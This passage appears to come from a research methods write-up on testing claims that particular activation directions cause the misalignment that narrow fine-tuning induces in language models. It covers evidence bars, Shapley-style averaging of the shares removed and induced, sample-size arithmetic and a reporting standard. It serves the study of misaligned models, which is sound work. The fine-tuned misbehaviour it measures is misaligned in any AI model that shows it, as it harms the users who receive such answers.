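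| They are its main route | Share removed, and the average of both shares: lower limits above 50% | The same, plus a heavily used but unrelated subspace | Five training seeds on each of two datasets |
| They are its only route | The main-route bar, plus a share removed with a lower limit above 95% for every behavior and type of prompt | The same, plus a new search for directions in the treated model | The same, with cues from the training domain |
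| The same few serve every model and dataset | The bar for the strength claimed within one model, met by directions from other fine-tunes | Random directions put through the same transfer | Three seeds on six datasets in each of five model families |

As in the earlier two-route example, the share induced by a direction and the share removed by undoing everything else add up to 100%, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The average of the share induced and the share removed for the direction, plus the same average for everything else, therefore also comes to 100%. If the direction's average is above 50%, it accounts for more than all the other changes together, which is a reasonable meaning of "main". Game theorists call this way of dividing a joint result between two contributors the Shapley value.

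Averaging the share removed and the share induced also avoids errors that come from relying on one test. Suppose fine-tuning creates two equal routes to misbehavior, both active in every answer. If either route is enough on its own, removing one eliminates 0% of the misbehavior, while activating one alone induces 100%. If both routes are necessary, removing one eliminates 100%, and activating one alone induces 0%. The average is 50% in both cases, so neither route counts as the main one. The separate requirement for the share removed excludes directions that could cause most of the misbehavior but whose removal makes little difference because other mechanisms still produce it.

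The interval should account for variation between training runs. If the share has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs, the average would need to be about 62% with five seeds, or about 75% with three, to pass the 50% threshold. The two extra training runs could therefore be worthwhile.

The bar for calling the directions the only route is 95% rather than 100% because no experiment can show that no misbehavior remains. Even 95% takes many answers to establish when misbehavior is rare. If none of 400 answers is misaligned after the reset, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. For a fine-tune that started at 40%, that would mean the reset removed at least 98% of the misbehavior. For one that started at 5%, it would mean a removal of at least 85%, and passing the bar would require about 1,200 answers with none misaligned. These figures assume that the starting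 rate is known and the answers are independent, so a real study would need more answers.

A direction that works in every model and dataset can still fail some tests. If each test has a 95% chance of confirming that it works, a grid of 324 donor and recipient pairs would produce about 16 failures. Researchers should repeat the failed pairs with new answers and new seeds, and give up the claim that the direction works everywhere if the failures recur.

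### A short reporting standard

Whatever bar a study chooses, readers need five things to judge the result:

1. Bars fixed in advance. Before running the interventions, the researchers publish the strength of the claim, the bar, its scale, the questions, the judge, the layers and the rule for choosing directions.
2. Both shares with intervals. The study gives the share removed and the share induced, along with the four misalignment rates behind them. Nadaf reports a ratio only when the interval for its denominator excludes zero, which is a good general rule.
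3. Random controls. The study reports every control separately and states how far each one moved the activations.
4. The residual by behavior. The study breaks down the remaining misalignment by type, seriousness and kind of prompt, and prints the most serious answers in full.
5. Capability costs. The study measures coherence, refusals and general ability, whether the model keeps the narrow skill it was trained on, and whether it can still portray a bad character when a user asks for one.
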